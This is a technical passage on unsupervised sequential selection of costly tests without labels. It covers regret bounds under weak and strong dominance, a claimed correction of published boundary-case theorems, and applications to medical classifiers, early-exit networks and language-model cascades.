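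Verma also compared the three algorithms on the medical data. USS-TS had by far the lowest regret, and USS-UCB did better than Algorithm 2. But he ran USS-UCB with α = 0.5 and Algorithm 2 with its original α = 1.5. The number of comparisons a clinic needs is proportional to α, so Algorithm 2 had to explore about three times as much. With three tests, the two algorithms otherwise make nearly the same choices, so the difference in α probably explains most of the difference in their regret. The guarantee for USS-UCB requires α to be above 0.5, so it doesn't cover the version Verma ran.

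The medical datasets are small. Verma cycled through the records in a fixed order, so 10,000 rounds amount to about 13 passes through the diabetes data and 34 through the heart data. The results show how quickly an algorithm finds the best test for these patients, but they are weak evidence about other patients. Verma also chose the prices, which determine both which test is optimal and whether weak dominance holds.

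### Moving the prices through the boundary

In 2016, Hanawal and colleagues simulated three tests with error rates of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 to see what happens at the boundary of weak dominance. To violate strong dominance, they added errors of up to 10% in tests 2 and 3 on cases that test 1 got right. They set the price of test 1 to zero, fixed the total price of all three, and varied the other two prices so that test 2 stayed optimal while the ratio ρ moved from above 1 to below 1. The regret per round of Algorithm 2 rose sharply as ρ approached 1 from above, with a visible transition at 1. Verma and colleagues later found a similar transition at a margin of zero.

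The rise just above 1 has a different cause from the high regret below it. Instances just above 1 are learnable, but their margin is so small that the algorithm needs more rounds than the simulation provides. Even if Algorithm 2 ran all three tests in each of 10,000 rounds, its confidence term would still be about 0.037. That is larger than a margin of 0.02, so the algorithm would keep running test 3 on an instance with that margin, just as it would on one where weak dominance fails. With more rounds, the regret per round would fall in the first instance but not in the second.

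### Learning with and without labels

In the same paper, Hanawal and colleagues measured how much the missing labels hurt the learner's performance. They compared Algorithm 2 with a version that is told after each round whether the outputs were correct, and so can estimate differences in error rates directly. They used the diabetes and heart data, drew a record at random in each round, and averaged over 20 repetitions. To put dollar prices and mistakes on the same scale, they multiplied the prices by a factor they chose.

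The version with labels had lower regret. Without labels, the regret was still sublinear, and Hanawal and colleagues describe it as within a constant factor of the regret with labels in typical cases.

In the diabetes scenario, the third and last test is optimal. This is the easiest case for Algorithm 2, because weak dominance holds automatically and the algorithm runs the last test whenever it is unsure. It can add regret only by stopping too early, which the upper confidence bound is meant to prevent. The heart-disease scenario is a more demanding comparison because the first test is optimal, so the algorithm has to run many unnecessary tests before it can stop.

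### Choosing by patient

USS-PD extends these methods to a clinic that knows something about each patient in advance, such as age or symptoms. (PD stands for pairwise disagreement.) Verma and colleagues introduced it in 2020, together with contextual weak dominance. It uses their logistic model of disagreement, in which, for each pair of tests i and j,

P(tests i and j disagree, given x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = θ_ij · Φ_ij(x).

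Here Φ_ij(x) is a known list of features computed from the patient's information x, and θ_ij is an unknown list of weights, one for each feature. The function turns any number z into a probability.

1. Run all K tests on the first m patients, where m is large enough for the data to determine every weight.
2. For each pair, find the weights that make the observed agreements and disagreements most probable.
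3. For a new patient, start with test 1. Compute z from the estimated weights and add a confidence term, which is larger if the clinic has compared the two tests on few similar patients. Convert the result into a probability.
4. Stop if the extra cost of every later test is greater than the probability for that pair. Otherwise go on to the next test and repeat the check.
5. Update the weights of all pairs among the tests just run.

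A clinic that has compared two tests on thousands of young patients but only a few old ones can stop exploring early for young patients and continue for old ones.

With high probability, the regret after n patients is of order K·d·log n / ξ², where d is the number of features. More features require more exploration because there are more weights to estimate. Because the margin ξ must hold in every context, a small group of patients with a narrow margin weakens the guarantee for everyone. The proof also assumes that patients arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that their features vary enough to identify every weight.

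Verma and colleagues tested USS-PD on 5,000 synthetic records with three features each, using five classifiers and four lists of prices. Regret grew linearly under the first list, which violates contextual weak dominance. Under the other three, regret was lower when the margin was larger. A version that received the true labels had lower regret, as in the simulations without contexts.

They also used the diabetes data, with three lists of prices under which contextual weak dominance did not hold for all patients. Here they measured total expected loss, which is the price of the tests plus the expected mistakes. USS-PD had a lower total loss than always stopping at test 2, always stopping at test 3, or choosing a test at random. They did not compare it with always stopping at test 1, which was the best fixed choice in three of the five diabetes instances without contexts. The comparison therefore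 does not show whether choosing by patient was better than the best single stopping point.

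## The boundary case and uniform guarantees

USS-UCB needs about log n / ξ² comparisons to identify the right test, so its guarantee weakens as the margin ξ shrinks, and there is no guarantee at ξ = 0. A margin of zero means that ρ = 1, so the extra cost of some later test exactly equals the probability that it disagrees with the optimal test. A clinic will rarely meet this exact equality, but it may come close, and a uniform guarantee has to cover every such instance. The published papers conflict on whether such a guarantee exists.

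Hanawal and colleagues allow ρ = 1, and they state in Theorem 3 of their 2016 paper that the worst-case regret over all weakly dominant instances then grows linearly, so the class would be learnable but not uniformly learnable. Verma and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that a class including ρ = 1 is not learnable at all. For the class without ρ = 1, they state a uniform regret bound of order n^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. They see no contradiction between this bound and the earlier theorem, because the earlier class includes instances with ρ = 1.

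Verma repeats both statements in his thesis, where the uniform bound is Theorem 4. The proceedings pages for Hanawal et al. (2017) and Verma et al. (2019) show no erratum.

Both statements about ρ = 1 are wrong. The best algorithm's worst-case regret is of order n^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, whether we allow or exclude ρ = 1. We can prove this with two instances and a simple algorithm.

### Two instances at the boundary

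The argument against ρ = 1 uses a pair of instances that Hanawal and colleagues constructed and Verma and colleagues reuse. Test 2 costs 1/4 more than test 1 in both, and ε is a small positive number. Here is one way to fill in the details.

| | World C | World D |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests right | 3/4 | 3/4 − ε |
| Only test 1 right | 1/8 | 0 |
| Only test 2 right | 1/8 | 1/4 + ε |
| Disagreement probability | 1/4 | 1/4 + ε |
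| Expected loss at test 1, excluding C_1 | 1/8 | 1/4 + ε |
| Expected loss at test 2, excluding C_1 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Better test | Test 1, by 1/4 | Test 2, by ε |

World C has ρ = 1, since the extra cost and the disagreement probability are both 1/4. World D satisfies weak dominance automatically because its last test is optimal. (The 2016 paper's own table for the construction gives error rates of 1/4 where its entries add up to 1/2, but this doesn't affect the gap. If error rates must fall strictly along the cascade, we can make test 2 slightly more accurate in world C, which changes the gap only slightly.)

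Suppose also that half of the patients are ill, and that being ill has no effect on which tests are right. Test 1 is then positive for half of the patients in both worlds, and its result does not help predict whether test 2 will disagree. A clinic that stops at test 1 therefore learns nothing about which world it is in. Each time it runs test 2, it observes whether the two tests disagree, which they do with probability 1/4 in world C and 1/4 + ε in world D.

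According to the proof of Proposition 1, a sound algorithm has to check whether the disagreement probability is at most 1/4, which no finite amount of data can settle. The proof concludes that an algorithm with sublinear regret in world C must have linear regret in world D once ε is small enough.

But how small ε has to be depends on the number of patients. If ε is 0.01, a clinic can reliably tell 0.25 from 0.26 after a few tens of thousands of comparisons. If ε is 0.001, it needs a hundred times as many, but it can still detect the difference. Learnability requires sublinear regret on each fixed instance, and in each fixed world D, ε stays the same as the number of patients grows.

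A clinic can therefore use one algorithm to learn in world C and in every world D. It runs test 2 on a small and shrinking share of patients. For the others, it stops at test 1 if the estimated disagreement is below a threshold of 1/4 plus a tolerance that shrinks more slowly than the error in the estimate. The estimate eventually stays below the threshold in world C and above it in world D, where the tolerance falls well below ε.

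This reply is not enough to refute the claim of linear worst-case regret, because that claim allows ε to depend on n. For any number of patients, some ε is too small to detect. But if the clinic then wrongly stops at test 1 in world D, its regret is only ε per patient. In worlds A and B, which we used to prove the unrestricted problem unlearnable, the feedback was identical and each mistake added 0.1 to the regret. Here the feedback becomes identical only as the regret from one of the mistakes goes to zero.

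### How much regret the pair forces

The clinic faces the same trade-off as the spam filter that had to pay for labels. Telling the two worlds apart takes about 1/ε² runs of test 2, and each run adds 1/4 to the regret in world C. Always stopping at test 1 in world D adds nε. The two amounts balance at ε = n^(−1/3), where both are of order n^(2/3).

We can turn this into a proof. Let m be the expected number of patients, out of n, on whom the clinic runs test 2 in world C. The clinic's regret in world C is then m/4. Assume n ≥ 64 and set ε = n^(−1/3).

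1. **Limit how differently the algorithm can behave.** By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two worlds by at most √(D/2). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the clinic sees in world C and what it sees in world D. Only runs of test 2 contribute to D, and each contributes at most 16ε²/3. The probabilities therefore differ by at most 1.64 ε√m.
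2. **Suppose m is at least n^(2/3)/4.** The regret in world C is then at least n^(2/3)/16.
3. **Suppose m is smaller.** Then ε√m is below 1/2, so the probabilities differ by less than 0.82. In world D, the clinic therefore runs test 2 on at most m + 0.82n patients on average. Since m is below n/16, it stops at test 1 for more than n/16 patients and loses ε on each. The regret in world D is again at least n^(2/3)/16.

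Every algorithm thus has a regret of at least n^(2/3)/16 in one of the two worlds. For a million patients, this is 625.

Excluding ρ = 1 doesn't help. We can lower the disagreement probability in world C by an amount far smaller than ε, which gives world C a positive margin and hardly changes what the clinic sees. The same argument then gives almost the same lower bound, so no algorithm can beat the n^(2/3) rate on the strict class either.

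### A selector with a tolerance

An explore-then-commit algorithm is enough for the upper bound. It gathers data for a fixed number of rounds, then sticks with one choice for the remaining rounds.

1. Drop every test that costs over 1 more than test 1, since it can't be optimal.
2. Run all the remaining tests on the first m patients, and estimate the disagreement probability of every pair.
3. Find the earliest test i for which C_j − C_i ≥ (estimated p_ij) − δ for every later test j.
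4. Stop at that test for all remaining patients.

Without δ, step 3 would apply the weak-dominance selector to the estimates. The tolerance lets a test qualify when its comparison with a later test is too close to decide from the estimates. Suppose every estimate is within δ of its true value, and let i* be the optimal test.

The optimal test qualifies. Weak dominance gives C_j − C_i* ≥ p_i*j for every later test j, and p_i*j is at least its estimate minus δ. The algorithm therefore chooses either i* or an earlier test s. If it chooses s, then s has passed its comparison with i*, so

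C_i* − C_s ≥ (estimated p_si*) − δ ≥ p_si* − 2δ ≥ γ_s − γ_i* − 2δ.

The last step uses the fact that a gain in accuracy is never more than the disagreement. Rearranging gives

C_s + γ_s ≤ C_i* + γ_i* + 2δ.

So the chosen test is at most 2δ worse than the optimal one. This argument does not use the margin, so it also holds at ρ = 1. It holds for any number of labels, tests in any order of accuracy, and either tie-breaking rule.

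To find the regret, let L = log(K²n) and δ = √(L/(2m)). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value, then shows that all the estimates are within δ with probability at least 1 − 1/n. The first m patients add at most 2 each to the regret, since the remaining tests differ by at most 1 in cost and at most 1 in error rate. Each later patient adds at most 2δ. The total is lowest when m is about (n²L)^(1/3)/2, and it then comes to

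3 · L^(1/3) · n^(2/3),

plus a constant of at most 4 for rounding and for the small chance of a bad estimate.

With two tests and a million patients, the clinic would explore on about 12,400 patients and use a tolerance of about 0.025. The bound is about 74,300, or 0.074 per patient. If the clinic doesn't know how many patients it will see, it can plan for some number, then double that number and start afresh each time it reaches it. This multiplies the bound by a constant.

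The upper and lower bounds match up to a factor of L^(1/3). The class with ρ ≥ 1 is therefore uniformly learnable, which contradicts both the 2016 theorem and Proposition 1.

This also changes which class is maximal. Under the 2019 rule, which counts the last of several tied tests as optimal, the class with ρ > 1 remains learnable when we add world C, so it is not maximal even with two tests. The class with ρ ≥ 1, which is unlearnable according to Proposition 1, is maximal in that case. It excludes only the instances where test 1 is strictly better and the extra cost of test 2 is less than the probability that the tests disagree. For each of these, the class contains an instance with the same feedback in which test 2 is always right and strictly better, so no algorithm could learn both.

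### A uniform bound cannot stop at the boundary

We could have seen that something was wrong without finding the right rate, because a uniform sublinear bound for all instances with ρ > 1 would also have to hold in world C.

Mixing a small share η of new patients into world C, all of whom both tests diagnose correctly, lowers the disagreement probability from 1/4 to (1 − η)/4 and leaves the costs unchanged. Test 1 is still better by 1/4, because both tests have the same error rate. The margin is now positive, so the bound applies.

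If we fix an algorithm and the number of patients n, the clinic could see only finitely many sequences of test results, and the probability of each is a polynomial in η. The expected regret therefore varies continuously with η, and it approaches the regret in world C as η shrinks to zero. If the regret is below the bound for every positive η, it can't be above the bound in world C.

Every world D is in the strict class, so under the uniform bound the algorithm would have sublinear regret in world C and in every world D. According to the proof of Proposition 1, this is impossible. Proposition 1 and the uniform bound therefore can't both be right, and excluding only ρ = 1 doesn't remove the contradiction between linear and sublinear worst-case regret.

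### Where the proof for USS-UCB fails

Verma and colleagues state the correct rate for the strict class, but their proof doesn't establish it for USS-UCB, and their bound for that algorithm is false.

The proof starts from the guarantee for a fixed instance. To remove ξ, it introduces a threshold ξ′ below the margin, and uses ξ′ in place of ξ. It then picks the threshold that balances the terms of the bound, which is

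ξ′ = (24αK log n / n)^(1/3).

This choice is valid only if the margin is above ξ′. With two tests and α = 1, the threshold is about 0.35 after 10,000 patients and still about 0.087 after a million. A uniform bound must also hold for instances with smaller margins, which the proof does not cover.

In an ordinary bandit problem, the threshold applies to the gap, and an action with a gap below ξ′ adds at most nξ′ to the regret. The same reasoning works for two tests under strong dominance, where the margin of test 2 equals its gap whenever test 1 is optimal. Under weak dominance with yes-or-no labels, however,

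gap of test j = (margin of test j) + 2·P(optimal test right, test j wrong).

A later test can therefore have a tiny margin and a large gap. The clinic then finds it very hard to be sure that it should stop, and loses a lot on every patient while it is unsure.

The next table shows how large the regret can be in world C and its neighbours. It gives approximate regrets after a million patients for USS-UCB with α = 1 and for the explore-then-commit algorithm with the settings above. In the first four rows, test 2 costs 0.25 more than test 1 and each test is right in half of the disagreements, so test 2 is worse by 0.25 overall. The last row is world D.

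| Instance | Disagreement | USS-UCB | Explore-then-commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 0.1 | 0.15 | 350 | 3,100 |
| Margin 0.01 | 0.24 | 35,000 | 3,100 |
| Margin 0.001 | 0.249 | 250,000 | 3,100 |
| World C, margin 0 | 0.25 | 250,000 | 3,100 |
| World D, ε = 0.01 | 0.26 | almost 0 | 9,900 |

At a margin of 0.001, USS-UCB would need about 14 million comparisons before it could stop at test 1, so it runs test 2 on practically all of the million patients. Its regret is about n/4, or 250,000, which is nearly twice the published uniform bound of 3(3αK log n)^(1/3) n^(2/3), or about 131,000. For any larger number of patients n, we can choose a smaller margin that also gives a regret of about n/4. The worst-case regret of USS-UCB over the strict class is therefore linear in n.

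In world C itself, the upper confidence bound almost never falls below 1/4, regardless of the number of patients, so USS-UCB has linear regret on that one instance. Proposition 1 is correct about this algorithm but wrong to extend the conclusion to all algorithms. The abrupt change that Verma and colleagues saw in their simulations at a margin of zero likewise comes from how USS-UCB handles uncertain cases.

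Verma's thesis also states a uniform n^(2/3) bound for USS-TS, the version based on Thompson sampling, and describes the proof as maximising the instance-dependent bound over ξ. But if the gap stays fixed, the instance-dependent bound grows without limit as ξ goes to zero. The only other bound on the regret is n times the gap, which is linear in n, so a uniform sublinear bound would need a different argument.

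The explore-then-commit algorithm's protection has two drawbacks. It explores on 12,400 patients even when the margin is large, and in world D it accepts test 1 because a disagreement of 0.26 is within its tolerance.

With two tests, a clinic can get most of the benefit of both methods by capping the exploration in USS-UCB, much as Bartók and colleagues do in their algorithm for finite games. The clinic computes both a lower and an upper confidence bound on the disagreement. It stops at test 1 if the extra cost is above both bounds, and runs test 2 if the cost is below both. If the cost lies between them, the clinic runs test 2 on the t-th patient only if it has made fewer than t^(2/3) comparisons so far, and otherwise stops at test 1.

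On an instance with a fixed positive margin, the confidence interval eventually becomes narrow enough to decide the comparison, and the regret is still of order log n. In world C, the cap limits the regret to about n^(2/3)/4. In world D, the clinic may stop at test 1 for a while, but the number of comparisons keeps growing until the clinic can detect ε. Its total loss before then is at worst of order n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

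### What the finite-game theorem leaves open

Verma and colleagues also argue that n^(2/3) is the best possible rate, using the classification of finite games, whose nonzero rates are √n, n^(2/3) and n. They note that the strongly dominant class has the √n rate, and conclude that the weakly dominant class does not, because it contains the strongly dominant class. They rule out n because the weakly dominant class is learnable, which leaves n^(2/3).

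The inclusion shows only that the larger class's rate is at least √n, because a class can have the same rate as one it contains. A class can also be learnable and still have linear worst-case regret.

The classification doesn't apply under weak dominance, because it requires every distribution over the possible outcomes to be allowed. Strong dominance meets this requirement, but weak dominance restricts the probabilities without ruling out any outcomes. Suppose two tests err independently at rates of 0.3 and 0.1, half of the patients are ill, and test 2 costs 0.1 more. Test 2 is optimal, so weak dominance holds, and all eight combinations of diagnosis and test results have positive probability. Allowing every distribution over these eight outcomes would give the unrestricted problem, which has linear regret.

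When only some distributions are possible, the rate need not be one of those on the list. We show this with a smaller class of instances, all of which satisfy weak dominance with ρ ≥ 1. We keep world C but change world D so that test 2 is better by only ε^(4/3). We make test 1 right and test 2 wrong for a share (ε − ε^(4/3))/2 of the patients, and reduce the share for whom only test 2 is right by the same amount. The disagreement probability is still 1/4 + ε. The class consists of world C and the modified world D for every ε up to 1/4.

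The clinic still needs about 1/ε² comparisons to tell the worlds apart, and each adds 1/4 to its regret in world C. If it doesn't make them, it now risks regret of only nε^(4/3). Both amounts are of order n^0.6 when ε = n^(−0.3), and the lower-bound proof still works with these numbers. An explore-then-commit algorithm that compares the tests on about n^0.6 patients achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors, so the exponent for this class is 0.6.

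The whole weakly dominant class does have an exponent from the list, 2/3, because in world D the loss from a wrong choice can be as large as the difference in the feedback, and under weak dominance it can never be larger. Establishing the rate requires the two bounds proved above.

### Sound selectors that no algorithm can follow

World C also shows that a selector must be sound and must also be approachable through more and more precise versions of a tolerant rule. The selector for two tests switches abruptly when the disagreement probability passes the extra cost, and a clinic cannot determine from any estimate that it is exactly at that point. The clinic can still learn there because this selector can be approached in that way, but some sound selectors cannot.

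Suppose that test 2 costs 0.2 more than test 1 and that the disagreement probability p lies between 0.3 and 0.4. Test 2 is right in every disagreement if p is rational and in 60% of them if p is irrational. Half of the patients are ill, and which tests are right doesn't depend on whether the patient is ill, so p alone determines the feedback distribution.

In the rational case, test 2 lowers the error rate by p and is better than test 1 by at least 0.1. In the irrational case, it lowers the error rate by only 0.2p, which is at most 0.08, and test 1 is better by at least 0.12. The rule "run test 2 if p is rational, and otherwise stop at test 1" is therefore a sound selector. But no algorithm has sublinear regret on every instance in this class.

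To prove this, take any algorithm and let f_n(p) be the expected share of the first n patients for whom it stops at test 1. Sublinear regret would require f_n(p) to go to 0 for every rational p and to 1 for every irrational p.

1. **Start at a rational value.** For some n, f_n is below 1/4 there. Since f_n is a polynomial in p, it is continuous, so it also stays below 1/4 on a short interval around that value.
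2. **Move to an irrational value inside the interval.** For some larger n, f_n is above 3/4 there, and also on a still shorter interval inside the first.
3. **Keep alternating.** Choose each interval inside the previous one, with its endpoints included and its length shrinking to zero. The intervals close in on a single value of p.
4. **Look at that value.** There, f_n is below 1/4 for infinitely many n and above 3/4 for infinitely many others. It converges to neither 0 nor 1, so whether this p is rational or irrational, the regret is not sublinear.

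Statisticians had studied the underlying question long before. Cover (1973), in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, described a procedure that guesses after each observation whether the mean is rational. It makes only finitely many wrong guesses for every rational mean and for all irrational means except a set of total length zero. Dembo and Peres (1994), in *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing*, gave a general criterion for when a procedure can make only finitely many errors in every case. No procedure can do this when distinguishing rational from irrational means, so exceptions like Cover's are unavoidable.

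The existence of a sound selector, the criterion for learnability in the 2016 paper by Hanawal and colleagues, is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Call a rule continuous if the probability it gives each test varies continuously with the feedback distribution. For fixed costs, a class is learnable exactly when there is a sequence of continuous rules whose probability of choosing a suboptimal test goes to zero in every instance of the class.

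If an algorithm learns the class, then for every n we get such a rule by taking the expected share of the first n patients for whom the algorithm stops at each test. Conversely, given a sequence of continuous rules, the clinic can estimate the feedback distribution as before and apply one of the rules to the estimate. Because the rule is continuous, small errors in the estimate change its probabilities only slightly. The clinic moves on to the next rule only when it has enough data for that rule, so its probability of choosing a suboptimal test goes to zero.

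Weak dominance with ρ ≥ 1 meets this condition. With two tests, rule k can choose test 1 when the disagreement is at most the extra cost plus 1/k, choose test 2 when it is at least the extra cost plus 2/k, and shift gradually between them in between those values. Every rule then chooses test 1 if the disagreement is at most the extra cost, and every rule from some k onward chooses test 2 if the disagreement exceeds it.

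## Does dominance hold in practice?

Weak dominance depends partly on hidden diagnoses, so a clinic can't tell directly from its records whether the condition holds. What the clinic can establish from those records depends on how the selector uses them.

| What the disagreement rates show | Weak dominance |
|---|---|
| Test 1 qualifies | Holds |
| No test meets both of the selector's requirements | Fails |
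| The selector returns a later test | Undecided |

In the first row, test 1 is the best choice whatever the diagnoses are, because a test that qualifies always beats the later ones.

The last row includes worlds A and B, which have the same feedback although only world A satisfies the condition. The same ambiguity arises whenever test 1 doesn't qualify and each test adds to the cost. If all the test results stay the same but a coin toss decides the diagnosis of nearly every patient, all the error rates move towards one half, and the differences between them shrink until no later test is worth its cost. Test 1 is then optimal, and because it doesn't qualify, weak dominance fails. If error rates fell along the cascade before this change, they still do.

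A clinic can therefore trust its records when they indicate that it should stop at test 1. But the selector's advice to buy a later test always depends on an assumption that needs support from outside the feedback.

### Support from how the tests work

Sometimes the design of the tests guarantees strong dominance. Hanawal and colleagues give the example of error-correcting codes, which add redundant digits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors in transmission. Suppose several decoders work in sequence, and each changes the message only if some check on the digits fails. A correct message passes every check, so once one decoder produces the correct message, the later ones don't change it.

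A later medical test is rarely right about every patient the earlier test got right, even if it uses all the earlier test's information. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients are ill and test 1 cannot distinguish them from the others, so it makes the fewest mistakes by classifying everyone as healthy. Test 2 adds a measurement that is high in 50 patients, of whom 35 are ill, and low in the other 50, of whom 5 are ill. It makes the fewest mistakes by classifying the first group as ill and the second as healthy. This halves the mistakes from 40 to 20, but 15 healthy patients whom test 1 classified correctly are now classified as ill.

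If the design doesn't guarantee dominance, the clinic needs patients with known diagnoses to check it. A labelled sample can show that violations are rare, but not that they never happen. If none of 300 labelled patients shows a violation, the true rate could still be about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, the clinic could overstate the gain in accuracy by 0.02.

### Diabetes and heart disease

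Hanawal and colleagues measured violations of strong dominance in their two medical datasets. For each dataset, they trained one classifier on cheap information from the patient's history and another on all the measurements, then compared both classifiers' predictions with the true diagnoses of patients held out from training. The first three rows below are their figures, and the others follow from the identity for yes-or-no labels.

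| | PIMA Diabetes | Heart Disease |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of test 1 | 0.32 | 0.305 |
| Error rate of test 2 | 0.23 | 0.169 |
| Test 1 right, test 2 wrong | 0.065 | 0.051 |
| Gain in accuracy from test 2 | 0.09 | 0.136 |
| Disagreement probability | 0.22 | 0.238 |
| Share of disagreements in which test 2 is right | 70% | 79% |

They regard violation rates of 6.5% and 5.1% as small enough to justify the idea of strong dominance, and report similar behaviour in other datasets that include costs. The rates are small as a share of all patients, but not compared with the gain from test 2. In the diabetes data, test 1 is right in three out of ten cases where the tests disagree, so a clinic that assumed strong dominance would estimate the gain at 0.22, more than twice its true value.

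The datasets are also small. Even if the figures cover every record, they come from about 50 patients in one dataset and 15 in the other, so the heart-disease rate could easily be off by two percentage points.

### The same tests at different prices

Hanawal and colleagues conclude that weak dominance holds in practice for real datasets. Violation rates alone can't establish this, because weak dominance also depends on the tests' costs. It fails if the extra cost of test 2 is between 0.09 and 0.22 for the diabetes classifiers above, or between 0.136 and 0.238 for the heart-disease classifiers. Each range is twice as wide as the violation rate for those classifiers.

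These costs are measured in mistakes, so the answer also depends on how much a clinic would pay to avoid a mistake. If the second diabetes test adds $40 to the bill, for example, its cost in mistakes is $40 divided by that amount.

| Value of avoiding a mistake | Better test | Weak dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $182 | 1 | holds |
| About $182 to $444 | 1 | fails |
| Above about $444 | 2 | holds |

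A clinic that values preventing a mistake at $200 is in the middle row. Test 2 prevents nine mistakes per 100 patients, which is worth $18 per patient, but the selector recommends it and the clinic wastes $22 per patient. A clinic with the same tests and the same kind of patients would be right to follow the selector if it valued preventing a mistake at $500.

In Verma's problem instances with three diabetes classifiers as tests, whether weak dominance holds also depends on the costs. Test 1 is optimal in both the first and fifth instances. In the first, tests 2 and 3 cost 0.23 and 0.40 more than test 1, and Verma marks weak dominance as holding. In the fifth, they cost 0.096 and 0.25 more, and he marks it as failing.

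A clinic with a measured violation rate may not need either dominance condition. If it knows that test 1 is right and test 2 wrong for 6.5% of patients, it can subtract twice that rate, 0.13, from the disagreement probability to get the true gain. Instead of assuming there are no violations, it assumes that its own patients have the same violation rate as the labelled sample.

### Networks with early exits

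Some neural networks have extra classifiers, called exits, that can classify easy inputs at an intermediate layer. The exits form a cascade of tests, each requiring the computation up to that point. Missing labels are a practical problem here because a network trained on one kind of text may have to work on another kind that nobody has labeled.

One bandit algorithm for choosing an exit without labels has provably sublinear regret under strong dominance. Its developers tested it on film and business reviews using ElasticBERT, a language model with several exits that they describe as "nearly" satisfying the condition. The closer the exits are in accuracy, the more nearly the condition has to hold. Suppose a later exit is one percentage point more accurate than an earlier one, but gets 1% of all inputs wrong that the earlier one got right. With yes-or-no labels, the two exits disagree on 3%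 of inputs, so the gain in accuracy judged by disagreement is three times the true gain.

Research on image classifiers had already found that a later exit can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, added exits to four network architectures trained on three image-classification tasks. For 50% of the images that the networks misclassified, an earlier exit had given the correct answer. In a network that misclassifies 10% of images, this would be 5% of all images.

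That figure counts an image if any earlier exit was right, so the violation rate for a single exit and the final layer may be lower. With many exits and many possible answers, some exit may also be right by luck. Still, half of the mistakes is too many to treat as exceptions. Kaya and colleagues use disagreement between exits as a sign that the final answer is likely to be wrong, whereas under strong dominance it would be a sign that the earlier answer was wrong.

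### Cascades of language models

Services that use language models often send each query to a small model first and pass it to a larger one if the small model's confidence is low. According to *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), such cascades generally rest on the assumption that the large model does better on all queries. This is close to strong dominance, and anyone with labelled queries can test it. If the large model is right whenever the small one is, no rule for choosing between their answers can be more accurate than always using the large model. If some rule is more accurate, the difference in accuracy is a lower limit on the share of queries that only the small model gets right.

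*SynConfRoute* (2026) reports such a case in code completion with Qwen models. Choosing between a 3-billion-parameter model and a larger one by confidence was more accurate than using either alone. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased the share of tasks escalated to the larger model from 32.4% to 83.8%, but the cascade solved fewer tasks. The higher threshold escalates every task that the lower one does, so the drop must come from the additional 51.4% of tasks, where the larger model solved fewer than the small one.

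This refutes strong dominance for these models, but weak dominance may still hold. If mistakes count heavily enough that the larger model is the best fixed choice, weak dominance holds automatically because that model comes last in the cascade. The service would then do no worse than the best fixed choice, although it could do better by choosing separately for each task.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for how much better it is to choose queries for escalation by a confidence score than at random. One term covers queries where escalation would replace a right answer with a wrong one, and another covers queries where it would replace a wrong answer with a right one. Under strong dominance the first term is zero, so the score is only needed to identify wrong answers that escalation would correct. Otherwise, it is also needed to avoid escalating queries whose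 right answers would become wrong.

Knowing when the small model is likely to be wrong may not be enough for this. Bouchard simulated confidence scores that predicted a model's own mistakes well, but mainly because they reflected how hard each query was for all the models. On three of five benchmarks, escalating by these scores was less accurate than escalating at random, by up to 1.8 percentage points. The later models often got the low-confidence queries wrong too.

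In the same experiments, two-model cascades with real confidence scores were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. This is not evidence against dominance, because a cascade can use an expensive model for some queries when the budget is too small to use it for all of them. The cascades also didn't have to rely on dominance, because Bouchard chose the models and thresholds using the correct answers to half of the queries.

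Stronger models limit how often dominance can be violated, because a later model can replace a right answer with a wrong one only on problems it gets wrong. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) measures how much accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, improves over the best single model if every model is called and a problem counts as solved when any answer is right. The improvement was between 0.22 and 0.59 percentage points for strong reasoning models, compared with 3.54 points in an earlier study of 11 small models, which followed a different protocol. Three strong models together solved about 98% of the problems, so few mistakes remained for another model to correct.

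Some apparent violations come from chance, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A model can even violate strong dominance when compared with itself. If it solves a problem with probability 0.9 on each attempt, there is a 9% chance that its first answer is right and its second is wrong. On MATH-500, calling the cheapest strong model three times was practically as likely to produce a correct answer as calling three different models once each.

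These violations matter to a service that pays for a second answer and uses it, but they don't show that the two models have different strengths. They may instead reflect random variation between runs, and distinguishing the two explanations requires repeated runs. The share of problems that at least one of the three strong models solves ranges from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answer is kept from each model. A violation rate of about one percentage point from a single run could therefore be mostly noise.

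### More than two answers

Reviews that are either positive or negative fit the yes-or-no theory, but images, mathematics problems and code have many possible wrong answers. As the three-label example showed, strong dominance is not enough for learning in these cases, because two models can disagree while both are wrong.

Two correct programs can differ in every line. Comparing their text would count this as a disagreement, so for code the service would have to compare what the programs do.

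A limit on the later model's error rate also limits how much the disagreement probability can overstate the gain, however many answers are possible. The overstatement equals twice the share of queries where only the earlier model is right, plus the share where both are wrong in different ways. The later model is wrong in all of these cases, so the overstatement is at most twice its error rate. If a service knows that its large model errs on no more than 2% of queries, the gain is at most 0.04 below the disagreement probability. The service can then be sure that the large model is worth using whenever the disagreement probability exceeds the extra cost by more than 0.04, without assuming either form of dominance.

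## Buying labels or changing the benchmark

A clinic that can't justify either dominance condition can still pay to find out the true diagnosis of some patients, or aim for a target easier to reach than the best fixed test.

### A price for the truth

Hanawal and colleagues leave purchases out of their problem because the true label often can't be obtained on the spot. Suppose the clinic can obtain it, for example by paying for a biopsy. We then add an action to the cascade in which the clinic runs all K tests, buys the true diagnosis at a price B, and acts on it. This action never leads to a mistake, so its loss is always C_K + B. It is equivalent to adding an error-free test at the end of the cascade.

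When the clinic buys a diagnosis, the signal consists of the K outputs and the diagnosis, which together are the whole outcome. The clinic can therefore calculate what every action would have lost on that patient, so the game is globally observable. Observability failed before because some healthy and ill patients had identical outputs, and the clinic can now tell them apart.

The simplest algorithm explores and then commits. The clinic buys the diagnosis for the first m patients and records how often each test is wrong. For everyone else, it uses the action with the lowest estimated loss.

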